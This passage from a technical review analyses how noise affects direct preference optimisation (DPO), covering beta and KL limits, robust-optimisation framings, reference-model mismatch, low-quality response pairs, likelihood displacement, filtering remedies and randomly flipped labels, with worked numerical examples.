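The premise about reliability is reasonable, since an SFT model imitates its examples, good or bad. To connect the width of the search to beta, Wu and colleagues replace the KL penalty from section one with a fixed limit, $\eta$:

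$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \eta.$$

The search is now limited to models within the radius $\eta$. A standard way to solve such a problem is to add the limit to the objective, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier. Here the multiplier is beta, and it equals the rate at which the best achievable reward rises as the radius grows. Their Theorem 3.1, which doesn't involve noise, shows that the solution gives the same formula for the reward as in section one, except that the radius now determines beta, written $\beta^*(\eta)$. A penalty and a limit therefore lead to the same family of models.

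Their Lemma 3.2 then gives beta in terms of the radius:

$$\beta^*(\eta) = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r(x,y)]}{2\eta}}.$$

The numerator is the variance of the reward among responses from the reference model. The lemma comes from Louis Faury and colleagues' *Distributionally Robust Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2019), which is about learning better decision rules from records of past decisions.

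One can derive the formula by first solving for the best model at each possible price. What remains is to choose the beta that minimises

$$\beta\eta + \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\right].$$

When beta is large compared with the spread of rewards, the second term is approximately the average reward plus $\text{Var}[r]/(2\beta)$. Minimising $\beta\eta + \text{Var}[r]/(2\beta)$ over beta gives the square root. The formula is therefore an approximation for a small radius, though Wu and colleagues state it as an equality. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey of the field, gives a general result of this type, in which the link to variance also holds only to leading order in the radius.

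The two-response example shows how much the approximation matters. If the reference model gives each response a probability of 0.5 and the rewards are 1 and 0, the reward variance is 0.25, and the exact radius for any beta can be calculated from the definition of KL divergence.

| True beta | Exact radius $\eta$ | Beta from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 | 2.03 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 1.06 |
| 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
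| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.42 |

The formula works well at a beta of 1 or more, but at the usual setting of 0.1 its result is too high by a factor of four. Real training also covers much larger distances than this example. Wu and colleagues measured a KL divergence of about 8 at $\beta = 0.1$ on HH data with 40% of the labels reversed. A larger radius never requires a larger beta if the reference model and the rewards stay the same, but the square root is not a reliable way to calculate beta.

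However, noise also affects the numerator, because it changes the reference model. When the reference odds in the example go from 4:1 to even, the variance of the reward rises from 0.16 to 0.25. With a fixed radius, the formula would then give a beta 25% higher. So beta should fall only if the radius grows faster than the variance.

The whole argument therefore depends on the premise that more noise requires a larger radius, which Wu and colleagues assume without deriving. They write that the "required search space expands" as noise increases, but neither the theorem nor the lemma connects the radius to the share of bad SFT examples.

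There is a good case for the premise when the comparisons are trustworthy enough to identify the target. To reach the same final model as before, with 92% on the good response, the radius has to be about eight times larger, because that model's KL divergence is 0.05 from the clean reference and 0.40 from the noisy one. In both experiments the comparisons stayed the same while the SFT data got worse, which favours a wider search. If the same careless process had produced both the SFT examples and the labels, a wider search would follow suspect labels, and the best beta might not fall at all.

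For similar reasons, the noise level is hard to infer from the best beta, although Wu and colleagues call beta a "noise reflector". Doubling all the rewards doubles the beta in the formula without changing the noise. The measure of distance matters even more. When Wu and colleagues replaced the KL divergence with alternatives on the unaltered HH data, the best reported beta ranged from 0.15 for KL to one-millionth for two of the others.

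### A best case presented as a worst case

Wu and colleagues use the same constrained problem to argue that DPO is a form of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), a method for protecting a model against data that differ from its training set. DRO solves

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{Q:\, D(Q, Q_0) \le \eta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\text{loss}(\theta)],$$

where $Q_0$ is the distribution of the training data and $D$ is a measure of distance. The inner maximum finds the distribution within the radius on which the model performs worst. The outer minimum chooses parameters that keep the loss low even there. This gives a guarantee, because if the real distribution lies within the radius, the expected loss on it can't exceed the worst case.

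The constrained problem behind DPO maximises reward over the trained model itself, so it has no such worst case. In the example with even reference odds, a radius of 0.11 includes models that put from 27% to 73% on the good response. The solution is the most favourable of these models, which puts 73% on the good response and has an average reward of 0.73. The least favourable has an average reward of 0.27. Choosing the best model within the radius may be sensible, but it does not guarantee a minimum level of performance if the reference model or the rewards are wrong.

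In an appendix, Wu and colleagues defend the comparison by referring to RLHF, which minimises a loss to train the reward model and then maximises reward. DPO combines the two stages. They add that DRO traditionally maximises a loss, but the quantity "varies in different applications". On this view, DRO starts from a flawed training distribution and DPO from a flawed SFT model, and both search nearby for something better.

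This reply shows a structural resemblance, but the two operations don't interact as they do in DRO. In DRO, the maximisation selects the data on which the outer minimisation has to perform well. DPO minimises an average loss over the recorded pairs, all weighted equally, and the maximisation never replaces those pairs with harder ones. Neither stage of RLHF contains an adversary, and substituting one into the other doesn't create one. The same formula also describes the target of RLHF, so any robustness that follows from it applies equally to RLHF.

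For comparison, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues apply DRO to the preference data, so that the trained model has to cope with preferences that differ from those in the dataset. Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, apply a worst case to the rewards. They estimate a reward $\hat{r}$ for each response with a possible error of up to $\kappa$, and choose the model that does best when every reward is as low as this allows. The solution is

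$$\pi(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{\hat{r}(x,y) - \kappa(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

If the good response's reward in the example is uncertain by 0.5 and the bad one's is certain, the effective gap falls from 1 to 0.5. With even reference odds and $\beta = 1$, the final odds fall from 2.7 to 1.6. Caution about the rewards therefore keeps the model closer to the reference. Wu and colleagues let the model move further away because they are addressing noise in the reference model itself, so both responses can be right.

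The evidence for this worst-case method is thin. Ahmed and colleagues found that it earned 6.9% more than DPO in a small simulated grid with safe and risky actions. When they tried a related adjustment on a language model with half a billion parameters, the model's preference accuracy on HH data stayed at 58%.

The missing worst case undermines the theoretical guarantee, but the experimental finding about beta doesn't depend on that guarantee. Noisy SFT data harmed DPO, and a smaller beta reduced the harm in the conditions that Wu and colleagues tested. This doesn't establish that DPO is inherently robust. The pointwise experiments compare DPO with itself at different settings, so they can't show that it withstands a bad reference model better than other methods do.

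### When the reference model did not write the pairs

A different line of theory reaches a less reassuring conclusion about DPO and its reference model. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, derive a limit on how much expected reward DPO can lose compared with the best possible model. Writing $\pi_{\text{gen}}$ for the model that generated the responses in the pairs, the limit is, up to constant factors,

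$$e^{-c/\beta} \;+\; \frac{1}{\beta}\sqrt{\frac{v}{n}} \;+\; \left\| \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_{\text{gen}}} - 1 \right\|.$$

The term $e^{-c/\beta}$, where $c$ is the smallest reward gap between the best response and the next best, is the error from staying near the reference model. This term shrinks as beta falls. The middle term is the error from having only $n$ pairs to train a model of complexity $v$, and it grows as beta falls. The last term, which neither a smaller beta nor more data reduces, measures the mismatch between the reference model and the model that generated the pairs.

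Beta cancels out of the last term. In the proof, a mismatched reference model causes an error in the implicit reward that is proportional to beta, and turning rewards into probabilities then divides that error by beta. RLHF trains its reward model without the reference model, which enters only through the KL penalty. The corresponding limit for RLHF therefore has a term for errors in the reward model but no mismatch term.

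This is consistent with the worked example, in which a smaller beta fully repaired the reference odds, because the formula gives only an upper limit on the loss. If a model can represent any set of probabilities, then as beta approaches zero it puts all its probability on the best response, whichever reference model it started from, so the mismatch does no lasting harm. Xu, Ye and colleagues report that in certain settings, however, a constant mismatch does leave a constant loss. Their proof also assumes that every response has at least some minimum probability, and the full limit is inversely proportional to that minimum. For a summary with a log-probability of −40, the multiplier would be more than $10^{17}$, so the result is useful for showing what affects the loss but not for predicting its size.

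Mismatch is also distinct from low quality. A poor model that wrote the pairs has zero mismatch when it serves as the reference, and an excellent reference model may be badly mismatched with pairs from a weaker one. Noisy SFT data can therefore increase or reduce the mismatch, depending on where the pairs came from.

The HH experiment illustrates this. Unidentified models wrote both the chosen and the rejected responses in HH. An SFT model that imitates only the chosen ones is better than those models on average, but somewhat mismatched with them. Replacing half of the chosen responses with rejected ones gives an even mixture, which should represent the original models more closely. Wu and colleagues would count this as 50% noise, but by the standard of Xu, Ye and colleagues it should be an improvement. Xu, Ye and colleagues trained their own HH reference model on both kinds of response.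 Their theory therefore supports the claim that DPO is sensitive to its reference model, but it doesn't explain why rejected responses in the SFT data should call for a smaller beta.

To reduce this sensitivity, Xu, Ye and colleagues propose doubly robust preference optimisation (DRPO), which estimates how often people would prefer the trained model's responses to those of the model that generated the pairs. A separate preference model first predicts this for newly generated responses. DRPO then corrects the prediction using the difference between the actual and predicted labels for each recorded pair, weighted by how much more likely the response is under the trained model than under the reference model. If the preference model is right, these differences average to zero, so wrong weights don't bias the estimate. If the reference model is right, the weighted differences cancel the preference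 model's errors. The bound on DRPO's loss therefore contains the product of the reference error and the reward error, which is zero if either error is zero.

They tested the estimate on film reviews with a 7-billion-parameter model. They used the untuned base model as the wrong reference, much like the setting with 100% noise in the other IMDB experiment, and random numbers as the wrong preference model. With 3,000 pairs, the mean squared error was 0.0004 when both were right, 0.008 with the wrong reference, 0.017 with the wrong preference model and 0.046 with both wrong. The pattern fits the theory, although the error with only the preference model wrong had almost stopped falling by 2,000 pairs, whereas the theory predicts that it approaches zero. This may be because the researchers capped the weights to keep them from becoming extreme.

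Evidence from actual training is harder to interpret. On Reddit summaries, the reference model had learned from a filtered set of human-written summaries, while other models had supplied many of the responses in the pairs. DRPO's summaries beat those of Dr. DPO, Wu and colleagues' variant, in 72.5% of comparisons, as judged by a GPT-4o model. On HH, where the reference model was a closer match, DRPO had little advantage. *Doubly robust alignment for LLMs*, a set of slides by Xu, Ye and colleagues on the same work, gives win rates over the SFT model of 84.8% for DRPO, 84.1% for DPO and 90.9% for Dr. DPO on general instructions. DRPO's larger advantage on the summaries would be expected if mismatch were the cause. But DRPO also generates new responses during training and uses a separate preference model, either of which could have helped with the summaries.

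*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a similar contrast. DPO improved only slightly on its SFT model for Reddit summaries but much more on HH, which the paper treats as partial evidence that the reference model was mismatched in the Reddit test. However, the two tasks differ in many other ways. The Reddit test by Rafailov and colleagues had a similar mismatch, and DPO still worked there, though the mismatch may have weakened its results.

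## Low-quality responses inside the preference pairs

In their pointwise experiments, Wu and colleagues added low-quality text only to the SFT data. Low-quality text in the DPO pairs has a more direct effect, because DPO raises or lowers the probability of those responses. Even when every label is right, the chosen response may be bad, the rejected response may be bad, or the two may be too similar for the model to learn anything useful from the pair.

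### A correct label on two poor summaries

As section one explained, comparisons show only the difference between two rewards. DPO therefore trains the model towards the same margin whether two summaries have rewards of 9 and 7 or of 1 and −1. In the second case, it still raises the probability of the better summary relative to the worse one, even though the better summary is poor.

This can make a model worse. Suppose an SFT model can write three summaries of the marriage-proposal post: one good, one vague and one gibberish. The pairs compare only the vague summary with the gibberish. With $\beta = 1$, the loss is lowest at a margin of 2. If each summary has its own adjustable score (the logarithm of its probability before rescaling), training raises the vague summary's score by 1, lowers the gibberish's by 1 and doesn't change the good summary's. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to one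 then gives the following result.

| Summary | Reward | SFT model | After DPO on these pairs | Best model for the true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 3 | 60% | 41% | 93% |
| Vague | 1 | 30% | 56% | 6% |
| Gibberish | −1 | 10% | 3% | 0.3% |
| Average reward | | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.9 |

The average reward falls even though the labels are accurate and the margin is exactly right. With $\beta = 0.1$, the vague summary would get more than 99.9% of the probability, and the average reward would fall to 1.0.

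Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, prove that DPO has no direct signal to raise the probability of a good response that is missing from the pairs. Their theorem states that this probability stays the same, which overlooks the rescaling. In the example, the good summary keeps its score but loses almost a third of its probability. They also show that a response in the pairs becomes more likely if it wins more often than the current model predicts. At the start of training, the model gives each response a 50% chance of winning any comparison, so by this result any response that usually beats its partners becomes more likely, however poor it is.

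The example leaves out generalisation. A real model has no separate score for each summary, and the qualities that make a vague summary better than gibberish may also make a good summary better than a vague one. Training on pairs of poor responses could therefore help the model or harm it, and only experiments can show which.

### Why the chosen response matters more

Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024) argue in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO is more sensitive to the quality of the chosen response than to that of the rejected one. Raising the probability of a poor chosen response takes probability away from other responses, including good ones, whereas lowering the probability of a good rejected response still leaves the model many other good responses.

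Morimura and colleagues also give a formal version of this argument. A training step changes the log-probabilities of the two responses by about the same amount in opposite directions, so if the chosen response is ten times as likely as the rejected one, its probability changes by ten times as much. This assumes that a step to raise the probability of one response leaves the other almost unaffected. They checked the assumption on 16 continuations that GPT-2-large wrote for the words "Let's talk about", and it largely held. But continuations of such an open phrase can be about anything, whereas two answers to the same question usually have much more in common.

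Pan and colleagues approach the question through the model that minimises the DPO loss. If $\pi_w$ is the distribution of chosen responses and $\pi_l$ that of rejected ones, and the two are independent, this model is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y|x)}{\pi_l(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$ and rejected responses drawn from the reference model, the formula reduces to $\pi_w$, so DPO trains the model to reproduce the chosen responses. Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of these responses limits how good the trained model can become.

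At the usual $\beta$ of 0.1, DPO can do better than the average chosen response. Suppose 60% of the chosen responses are good, compared with 40% of the rejected ones and 40% of the reference model's. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model writes good responses 60% of the time, but with $\beta = 0.1$ it does so more than 99.9% of the time. The formula still rules out learning to favour a kind of response that appears only among the rejected ones.

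### Experiments that vary the quality of each response

Pan and colleagues tested their prediction on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model after SFT. A reward model ranked five responses to each prompt, so the labels were right by the reward model's standard and only the quality of the text varied. The main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares answers to 805 instructions with another model's answers. The benchmark includes a correction for length. The SFT model's win rate was 12.7%.

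On UltraFeedback prompts, when the rejected response was always the worst one, the win rate rose from 25.8% to 36.5% as the chosen response went from second-worst to best. When the chosen response was always the best one, the win rate varied only between 33.6% and 36.5% as the rejected response changed.

Improving the chosen response also widens the quality gap between it and the rejected one, so Pan and colleagues built further datasets to separate the two effects. Better chosen responses, with the gap held roughly constant, added 7.1 points in one comparison and 8.7 in another. A wider gap with the same chosen responses added only 0.8 and 1.4. Per unit on the reward model's scale, better responses added 2.3 to 4.0 points, and a wider gap added 0.3 to 0.9. Keeping the gap constant meant improving the rejected responses too, so the larger gains come from improving both responses.

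Even training on pairs of the two worst responses doubled the SFT model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which suggests that the model generalised from them. On a smaller dataset, Open Assistant 2, training on such pairs lowered the score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 74.3% to 66.5%. Pairs of the best and worst responses lowered it only to 72.3%.

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran a finer-grained test in *Finding the Sweet Spot*. They sampled 200 responses per prompt from the model they were going to train, scored them with a reward model, and picked seven: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those nearest to five points in between. The lowest of these points is $\mu - 2\sigma$, where $\mu$ is the mean score and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. The response nearest to it is roughly the fifth-worst of the 200. They trained a separate model on each of the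 21 possible pairings. The table gives the length-controlled win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Rejected response | Chosen: $\mu-2\sigma$ | $\mu-\sigma$ | $\mu$ | $\mu+\sigma$ | $\mu+2\sigma$ | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 25.4 | 32.2 | 37.7 | 39.2 | 42.6 | 43.1 |
| $\mu-2\sigma$ | | 29.6 | 38.8 | 44.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| $\mu-\sigma$ | | | 31.3 | 43.7 | 47.7 | 47.8 |
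| $\mu$ | | | | 36.0 | 47.8 | 47.7 |
| $\mu+\sigma$ | | | | | 34.6 | 38.1 |
| $\mu+2\sigma$ | | | | | | 25.9 |

These results separate the three kinds of bad pair. Poor chosen responses lower the win rate: among pairs with a gap of $2\sigma$, it rises from 38.8% to 47.8% as the chosen response improves from $\mu$ to $\mu+2\sigma$. Pairs that are too alike also do worse. With the chosen response at $\mu+2\sigma$, the win rate is 34.6% for a gap of $\sigma$ and 47.8% for a gap of $2\sigma$, while widening the gap to $4\sigma$ adds almost nothing. Pairing the highest response with one at $\mu+2\sigma$ is about as unhelpful as pairing the two worst, even though both responses are good.

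A very poor rejected response also does some harm. When the highest-scoring response was the chosen one, rejecting the lowest-scoring response gave a win rate 5 points lower than rejecting the one at $\mu-2\sigma$. The other three models showed the same effect, though in one the difference was only 0.7 points. The highest–lowest pairs also produced the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues suspect indicates overfitting. These results are compatible with Pan and colleagues' finding that the worst response made the best rejected one, because theirs was the worst of only five and so probably much less extreme.

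Xiao and colleagues report that no pairing left a model worse than it had been after SFT, so the drop that is possible in the three-summary example did not occur on AlpacaEval 2 in these experiments. But a capable model's fifth-worst answer out of 200 is probably still coherent, and neither experiment used the kind of garbled text described in Wu and colleagues' definition.

### Masked and replaced tokens

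Wu and colleagues' own test with damaged HH conversations, mentioned in section two, comes closer to that definition. The table gives preference accuracy (%) after masking or replacing tokens. DPO reached 63.6% on undamaged data in their main experiment.

| Share of tokens damaged | DPO, masked | Dr. DPO, masked | DPO, replaced | Dr. DPO, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 58.77 | 59.21 | 57.84 | 58.45 |
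| 10% | 56.64 | 58.44 | 54.43 | 55.60 |
| 15% | 54.39 | 56.10 | 52.40 | 53.37 |

Replacing tokens did more damage than masking them, perhaps because a wrong word is misleading, while a mask shows where a word is missing. With 15% of the tokens replaced, DPO's accuracy was only slightly better than chance. Dr. DPO, which was designed for reversed labels, recovered less than 2 points in every case.

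These figures are difficult to interpret. Wu and colleagues don't specify whether they damaged prompts, responses or both, or whether the test conversations stayed intact. If the test texts were damaged too, part of the fall would be due to a harder test. The damage may also have made some labels wrong (see section two). Preference accuracy measures how well a model ranks existing texts, so it wouldn't show whether the model had started to write garbled text itself.

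### When the chosen response becomes less likely

Besides making a poor chosen response more likely, DPO can make a good one less likely, as section one noted. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this second effect likelihood displacement, and define it as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while the training loss also falls. The lost probability must go to other responses. Displacement is benign if these are as good as the chosen response, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

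Training on a single prompt with one-word answers shows the effect in its simplest form. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but most of the notable gains went to harmless variants such as lower-case "yes".

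This happens because of how a model scores words. It represents the text so far as a list of numbers, $h$, and each word $z$ has its own list, $W_z$. The word's score is the dot product $W_z \cdot h$. To make the model prefer "No" to "Never", training moves $h$ in the direction $W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}}$, which also changes the score of every other word.

In an invented example, each word is represented by two numbers, the first for agreement and the second for emphasis. "No" is $(-1, 0)$, "Never" is $(-2, 1)$ and "Yes" is $(1, 0)$. If "No" is preferred to "Never", the direction of training is the difference between them, $(1, -1)$. A step of that size changes the score of "Never" by −3, that of "No" by −1 and that of "Yes" by +1. The margin between "No" and "Never" grows by 2, as intended, but the model also becomes more likely to answer "Yes". Subtracting one negative word from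 the other cancels what they share, so the training step does nothing to preserve it.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If $H_w$ is the sum of the model's representations at each token of the chosen response and $H_l$ is the same sum for the rejected one, then

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - H_w \cdot H_w.$$

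A higher score predicts more displacement. When UltraFeedback pairs were split into groups of 512, ranking the groups by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by displacement, while the edit distance between the two responses did not predict displacement. The score also tends to be higher when the rejected response is longer, because a longer response adds more terms to $H_l$.

The most serious example comes from safety training, where Razin and colleagues had a model answer each dangerous request twice and marked refusals as better than compliance. The model already refused most of the time, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals, which a reward model then ranked. DPO on these pairs was meant to make the model refuse more often, but it lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%.

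A dataset can cause this failure without being noisy in Wu and colleagues' sense, because two good refusals in a nearly arbitrary order contain neither pointwise noise nor any serious pairwise noise. But some pairs contained two compliant answers, which are bad responses for this task, and training on those pairs alone also lowered the refusal rate. This supports the point of the three-summary example, since training on comparisons between two bad answers pushed the model further from the good one.

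Razin and colleagues think displacement may usually be benign in general instruction-following, because DPO has often improved performance there. It matters most when the range of acceptable answers is narrow, as with refusals.

### Filtering pairs by quality

The simplest remedy for a poor chosen response is to drop the pair. Morimura and colleagues' filtered DPO (fDPO) first trains a reward model on the preference data. At the start of each pass through the data, the language model writes a response to every prompt. If the reward model scores the new response above the chosen one, fDPO discards the pair permanently. As the language model improves, the standard for keeping a pair rises. In the three-summary example, the SFT model writes the good summary 60% of the time, so the first check has a 60% chance of removing the harmful pair.

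They tested this with small Pythia models on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of instructions. They labelled the pairs with another reward model, which they treated as the true standard. The chosen response was the best of 16 samples in the high-quality pairs and the better of two in the low-quality pairs. DPO did worse when trained on an equal mixture of both kinds than on high-quality pairs alone, while RLHF did about equally well on both datasets, probably because it uses the pairs only to train its reward model and then learns from responses it generates itself. With fDPO, a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on the mixture performed about as well as DPO did on high-quality pairs. The high-quality pairs also had a wider gap between their responses, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the chosen response's quality as cleanly as Pan and colleagues' does.

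A test on HH data used original responses for a quarter of the dataset and responses from the SFT model for the rest. GPT-4o preferred the DPO model's answers to the SFT model's 54.3% of the time on helpfulness and 89.1% on harmlessness. The figures for fDPO were 62.8% and 94.4%. In a small blind comparison, human judges preferred fDPO's answers to DPO's 66% of the time on helpfulness and 60% on harmlessness. Filtering didn't lengthen training, because the extra passes used fewer and fewer pairs.

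However, the method depends on its reward model. If the model scores a poor chosen response too highly, the pair tends to pass every check, so such pairs make up a growing share of the poor pairs that remain. The reward model is also trained on the same labels as DPO. The AlpacaFarm labels were correct by design, so it is unclear how well the filter would work if many labels were reversed.

*Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026) describes a system with a cruder filter, which discards malformed responses before the system forms any pairs and doesn't need to compare their quality. This removes the most obvious pointwise noise but leaves fluent, unhelpful text in place. The system also aims for pairs that differ greatly in quality but little in irrelevant features such as length.

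### Generating new responses

Another remedy is to replace the responses. Kim and colleagues argue (section two) that noise in the responses fades as developers collect more data and models keep generating new pairs, while label noise persists. The three-summary example supports their point about new pairs. If the SFT model writes two new responses for each pair, 84% of the pairs will include at least one good summary, which DPO can then learn to favour. But if the model writes a good summary only 1% of the time, 98% of the new pairs will still lack one.

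The experiments support the argument only in part. Xiao and colleagues found that pairing the highest-scoring sample with the lowest did not reliably improve results as the number of samples rose from 5 to 200, and it made Llama-3-8B-Instruct worse. Larger samples did help when they paired the best response from the whole sample with the worst of five chosen at random. With 400 samples per prompt, this gave a win rate of 49.1%, compared with 42.0% for the usual method.

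New rejected responses can't make up for poor chosen ones. When Pan and colleagues drew 10% of their data from the model's own responses, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% with good chosen responses, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% with poor ones.

There is a theoretical explanation for a related case, in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the current model writes all the rejected ones. With a small beta, every pair has a weight of about one half. The gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over a model's own samples, so the pushes against the rejected responses roughly cancel. Training is then close to ordinary SFT on the chosen responses, with a mild pull towards the reference model. The experimental results were consistent with this, with a win rate of 37.6% for this form of DPO and 35.8% for SFT on the same chosen responses. In this setting, the model learns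 almost entirely from the chosen responses, including any faults in them.

Repeated sampling can create a new problem. The safety pairs that reduced refusals came from the model's own responses, and most of these pairs did harm because a well-trained model had given the same kind of answer twice.

Kim and colleagues' benchmark experiment doesn't test their premise, because it reverses the preferences but leaves the responses unchanged. They are right that developers can replace bad text more easily than they can discover what people prefer. But the better text still has to be identified, and most of these experiments used a reward model to do that. If the model's scores are wrong, replacing poor responses may just exchange pointwise noise for pairwise noise.

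### Adding an SFT term

A third remedy changes the loss so that the chosen response's own probability counts:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(u) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w|x),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the new term. This is the SFT loss on the chosen response. It keeps pushing that response's probability up even after the margin has become large, which counteracts displacement.

In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, adding an SFT term prevented the fall in refusals, but filtering the data raised the refusal rate more than the SFT term did. The filter kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but the refusal rate fell when more pairs were kept. Discarding at least 85% of a dataset is a serious drawback, although many of the discarded pairs compared two answers of the same type and provided little training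 signal about refusing.

The SFT term is the wrong remedy when the chosen response is poor. In the three-summary example, it would push the model further towards writing the vague summary, and unlike the DPO term, it wouldn't weaken as the margin grew.

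## What reversed comparisons do to training, and why beta does not repair it

Suppose both summaries of the marriage-proposal post are well written and A is clearly better, but the dataset records B as the winner. DPO then makes A less likely and B more likely. One such entry does little harm among thousands of correct ones, but the harm grows as reversals become more common. Chowdhury et al. and Im and Li analyse the simplest case, in which comparisons are flipped at random at a fixed rate $\epsilon$.

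### How random flips shrink the margin

Section two's formula for the recorded preferences simplifies to

$$\tilde{p} = (1-2\epsilon)\,p + \epsilon,$$

where $p$ is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ and $\tilde{p}$ is the probability that the dataset records $y_1$ as better. As long as $\epsilon$ is below 0.5, $\tilde{p}$ is above 0.5 whenever $p$ is. The better response therefore still wins most of its recorded comparisons, but by a smaller majority. At a flip rate of 20%, for example, a 90% preference becomes 74%.

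If $u$ is the margin in favour of $y_1$, the average DPO loss over many similar pairs is

$$-\tilde{p}\,\log\sigma(u) - (1-\tilde{p})\,\log\sigma(-u).$$

This reaches its minimum when $\sigma(u) = \tilde{p}$, so the best margin is

$$u^* = \log\frac{\tilde{p}}{1-\tilde{p}}.$$

When raters always prefer $y_1$ ($p = 1$) and every label is correct, the loss keeps falling as the margin $u$ grows, so no finite margin minimises it. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of the labels is flipped, the best margin is $\log\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}$, which is 2.20 at a flip rate of 10%, 1.39 at 20%, 0.85 at 30% and 0.41 at 40%. Above 50%, the best margin is negative and the model learns the wrong order.

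Even a small margin $u$ can greatly change a model, because training multiplies the odds between the two responses by $\exp(u/\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 0.41 multiplies them by about 58. Given unlimited data, DPO would therefore strongly favour the better response even if 40% of the labels were wrong.

This calculation assumes that the model treats similar pairs alike, but a large model can also memorise individual labels. Most pairs appear only once in a dataset, so if a pair's label is reversed, the loss on that pair keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in the wrong response.

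### Why reversed pairs pull harder as the model improves

A pair's weight in the gradient is large when the model disagrees with the label (section one). If $u$ now denotes the margin in favour of the better response, a correctly labelled pair has weight $\sigma(-u)$, while a reversed pair has weight $\sigma(u)$ and pushes the model in the opposite direction. The table gives the reversed pairs' share of the total weight if every pair has the same margin.

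| Margin for the better response | Weight with a correct label | Weight with a reversed label | Share of pull from reversed pairs, 10% flips | Share of pull from reversed pairs, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 10% | 40% |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 23% | 64% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 45% | 83% |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 86% | 97% |

The average pull towards the better response is the difference between the two contributions:

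$$(1-\epsilon)\,\sigma(-u) - \epsilon\,\sigma(u) = (1-\epsilon) - \sigma(u).$$

At the start of training, when $u = 0$, this is 0.5 with clean labels but only 0.2 with 30% flips, so the model should learn more slowly. Wu and colleagues observed this on IMDB with GPT-2-large. After they randomly swapped 10% or 30% of the pairs, the model's KL divergence from the reference grew more slowly over one pass through the data.

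The average gradient falls to zero at the best margin from the previous calculation, and beyond that point the reversed pairs outweigh the correct ones. A smaller beta only moves this point further from the reference model. With 10% flips, the best margin is 2.20 at either $\beta = 0.1$ or $\beta = 0.01$, but to reach it the better response must gain 22 nats of log-probability relative to the worse one at $\beta = 0.1$, and 220 at $\beta = 0.01$.

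### Why no single beta restores the preferences

The comparisons change the log-odds between two responses by $u^*/\beta$, so halving beta doubles their effect. But no single change of scale can undo random flips (see section two), because flips shrink strong preferences much more than weak ones. The table shows the effect of a 20% flip rate and the beta that would restore the effect each preference had at $\beta = 0.1$ without flips.

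| True preference | True log-odds | Recorded preference | Recorded log-odds | Beta needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 | 0.059 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 | 0.048 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79.4% | 1.35 | 0.029 |

A beta of 0.048 restores the 90% preference, but it makes the 60% preference too strong, as if its log-odds were 0.51, and leaves the 99% preference too weak, as if its log-odds were 2.83. Reversing 20% of comparisons caps the recorded log-odds at 1.39, so a 99% preference looks almost the same as a certain one.

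Chowdhury and colleagues describe this change in the log-odds as a bias, and collecting more pairs with the same flip rate doesn't remove it. The change also means the recorded preferences no longer fit the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose response A beats B with log-odds of 0.41 and beats C with log-odds of 4.60. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these are differences between rewards, so B must beat C with log-odds of 4.19. After 20% of comparisons are flipped, the log-odds are 0.24 for A over B, 1.35 for A over C and 1.33 for B over C. No set of rewards can match all three, because 0.24 and 1.33 add up to 1.57 rather than 1.35.

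DPO cannot fit all three comparisons exactly. If the dataset contains equal numbers of each, the loss is lowest when the gap is about 0.19 between A and B and 1.25 between B and C. Dividing beta by 2.2 would restore the first gap, but restoring the second would require dividing it by 3.4.

If all the preferences are weak, flips multiply every log-odds value by roughly $1-2\epsilon$, and multiplying beta by the same factor would almost undo the distortion. But this works only if the dataset is large enough to estimate the weakened preferences accurately.

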